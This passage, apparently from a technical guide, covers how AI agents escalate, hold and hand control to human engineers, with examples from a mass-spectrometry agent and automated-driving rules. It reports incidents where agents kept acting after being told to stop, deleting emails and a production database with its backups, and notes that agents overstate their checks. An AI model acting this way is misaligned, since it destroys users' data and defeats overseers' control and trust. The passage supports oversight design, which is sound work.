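Raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to a human rose from 5% to 80%. This is hard to reconcile with another result, in which removing the threshold entirely lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points.

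### Retrying once, then holding

Some actions use up something that no undo can replace. In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies the chemicals in a sample by blasting material off its surface. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so the researchers reserved spare spots on each sample for a limited number of retries.

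The instrument pauses at checkpoints and continues only after an explicit decision from the agent. The agent can accept a measurement, correct a setting and measure again on a spare spot, or retry once with the same settings if the problem looks temporary. If the retry fails or the agent can't classify the problem, it *escalates and holds*, which means it calls the researcher and leaves the instrument paused.

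During an 8.1-hour run, the instrument's ion source cut out in the middle of a measurement. The agent discarded the result and tried a spare spot, but the signal was about 30% too low. It concluded that the fault was not temporary, called the operator and waited. The operator realigned the source, and work resumed 13 minutes after the failed retry ended. The agent completed the last 28 of the 35 measurements without anyone intervening at the instrument.

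This was a single fault in a single run, but the design is useful because the instrument moves only when it receives a decision, so it stays still if the agent crashes or can't decide. Holding also did little harm, since a paused instrument destroys no more of the sample. A broken web service continues to fail its users during a hold, so its operators need to choose a safe state in advance, such as a read-only mode or a backup site, and decide whether the agent may switch to it without approval.

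### Stops and handovers that fail

An agent can also fail to give up control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems, from chatbots to autonomous agents. In 42 of them, someone recognised a problem, but an attempt to stop the system, override it or transfer control to a human did not restore human control. In 17 of these, the system was acting with high autonomy.

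An agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's email. The user repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. In another incident, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

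Two related groups of cases overlap with these incidents. In 60 cases, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. In 42 cases, the people affected could not undo or repair the damage. Wang and colleagues warn that these numbers come from press reports and public databases, so they don't measure how often handovers fail in practice.

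The incidents do show that a stop command needs a separate channel from ordinary instructions. Users who regained control usually did so from outside the interface they had been using to instruct the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition is not a firm limit. An engineer's stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to the system instead of sending the agent a message.

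The same applies when the agent hands over voluntarily, because a delayed retry or a command from a second agent may arrive after the engineer has started work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a remedy in which every transfer of control gets a new number and the protected system rejects commands that carry an old one. This works even if the old agent never detects that it has lost control. The deleted backups illustrate the reason for another of Jarmak's recommendations, which is to keep the means of recovery out of reach of whatever might fail.

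### What the engineer needs to receive

The engineer needs to know what the agent was trying to do and why it gave up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the handover include the original task word for word, the condition that triggered the handover and the evidence for it, and next steps clearly labeled as suggestions.

After a failed fix, the message should also list each change and whether it has been undone, is still in place or has an unknown status. An unknown status can be the most dangerous, because the engineer may repeat an action that has already worked. The list should come from the log of tool calls, because agents often overstate what they have checked. In the running example, the agent could attach the probe results and the likelihood ratio so the engineer can continue the same test.

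The engineer may be asleep or dealing with another incident, so after sending this message, the agent should keep the system in its safe state until the engineer explicitly accepts control. If the engineer doesn't answer, the agent should call someone else.

Car regulators require a similar confirmation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed without continuous driver input. When such a system signals the driver to take over, taking hold of the wheel switches it off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver can also take over by deliberately overriding the controls or switching the system off.

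### Warning before abandoning

The regulation has been in force since 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It also separates the warning from the decision to stop. When the system detects an unexpected situation that it can't handle, it must immediately ask the driver to take over, but it keeps driving. It must make the request more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system waits until at least ten seconds after the request before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately. Once stopped, the car can't move off again without manual input.

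A driver taking over from an automated car needs time to become effective. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on such handovers, defines the *takeover time* as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, and the *time budget* as how long the driver has before the system disengages. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) recommends a budget of 12 seconds in complex surroundings and 8 seconds in simple ones. An engineer needs minutes, and may acknowledge a call before understanding the incident, so operators should measure the time from the call to the engineer's first useful action.

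Suppose the engineer in the running example needs 10 minutes to get ready after being alerted. If the agent calls only when the likelihood ratio reaches 100, it detects a failed fix after about 10 minutes, and the engineer is ready after about 20. A two-stage rule could warn the engineer when the ratio reaches 7 and abandon the fix at 100. The warning would go out after about 5 minutes, so the engineer would be ready after about 15.

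Warning the engineer at a ratio of 7 produces more false warnings than waiting for 100. About 7% of working fixes reach 7 before the SPRT accepts them, while only 0.6% reach 100. A single threshold of 7 would have the engineer ready just as soon, but the agent would then abandon that 7% of working fixes and might undo them.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often fixes fail. If 30% fail, the warning saves about 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes of outage per fix on average, and about 4.6% of all fixes lead to a needless warning. The warning is therefore worthwhile if a needless one does less harm than about 1.5/0.046 = 33 minutes of outage. If only 5% of fixes fail, that limit drops to about 4 minutes, and it may be better to wait for stronger evidence.

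The agent can save engineers unnecessary work by withdrawing false warnings early. After a false warning, the SPRT takes about 16 more minutes on average to accept the fix, and by then the engineer is already at work. The ratio falls back to 1 in about 8 minutes, so if the agent withdraws the warning at that point, the engineer can often stand down before starting. The agent should continue the test after the withdrawal, because a ratio of 1 means only that the evidence is balanced.

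### When the chance to undo runs out

Many fixes are reversible only for a while. If an agent switches a service to a backup database, new orders accumulate there, and after some time switching back would lose them. Suppose that point comes at minute 20.

In the earlier cost example, a needless handover cost 30 and continuing with a failed fix cost 10, which put the threshold at a 75% probability of failure. If missing the last chance to undo adds another 110, continuing with a failed fix costs 120, and the threshold falls to 30/150, or 20%. With 30% of fixes failing, the agent should undo the switch at minute 20 if the likelihood ratio is above 0.58. The ratio starts at 1, which is already above 0.58, so the agent needs evidence that the fix works to keep it.

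A fix that is irreversible from the start has no such period, so the agent has to make this calculation before it acts. If the possible damage is large, it should ask for approval first.

The longer the engineer takes to respond, the earlier the agent has to send a warning. For events that a driving system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, UN Regulation 157 requires the system to ask the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop before it gets there if nobody responds. If the engineer is to decide about the database and needs ten minutes to respond, the agent has to send the warning by minute 10. With a ten-minute hold-off, it has no usable readings by then, so it should notify the engineer when it makes the switch.
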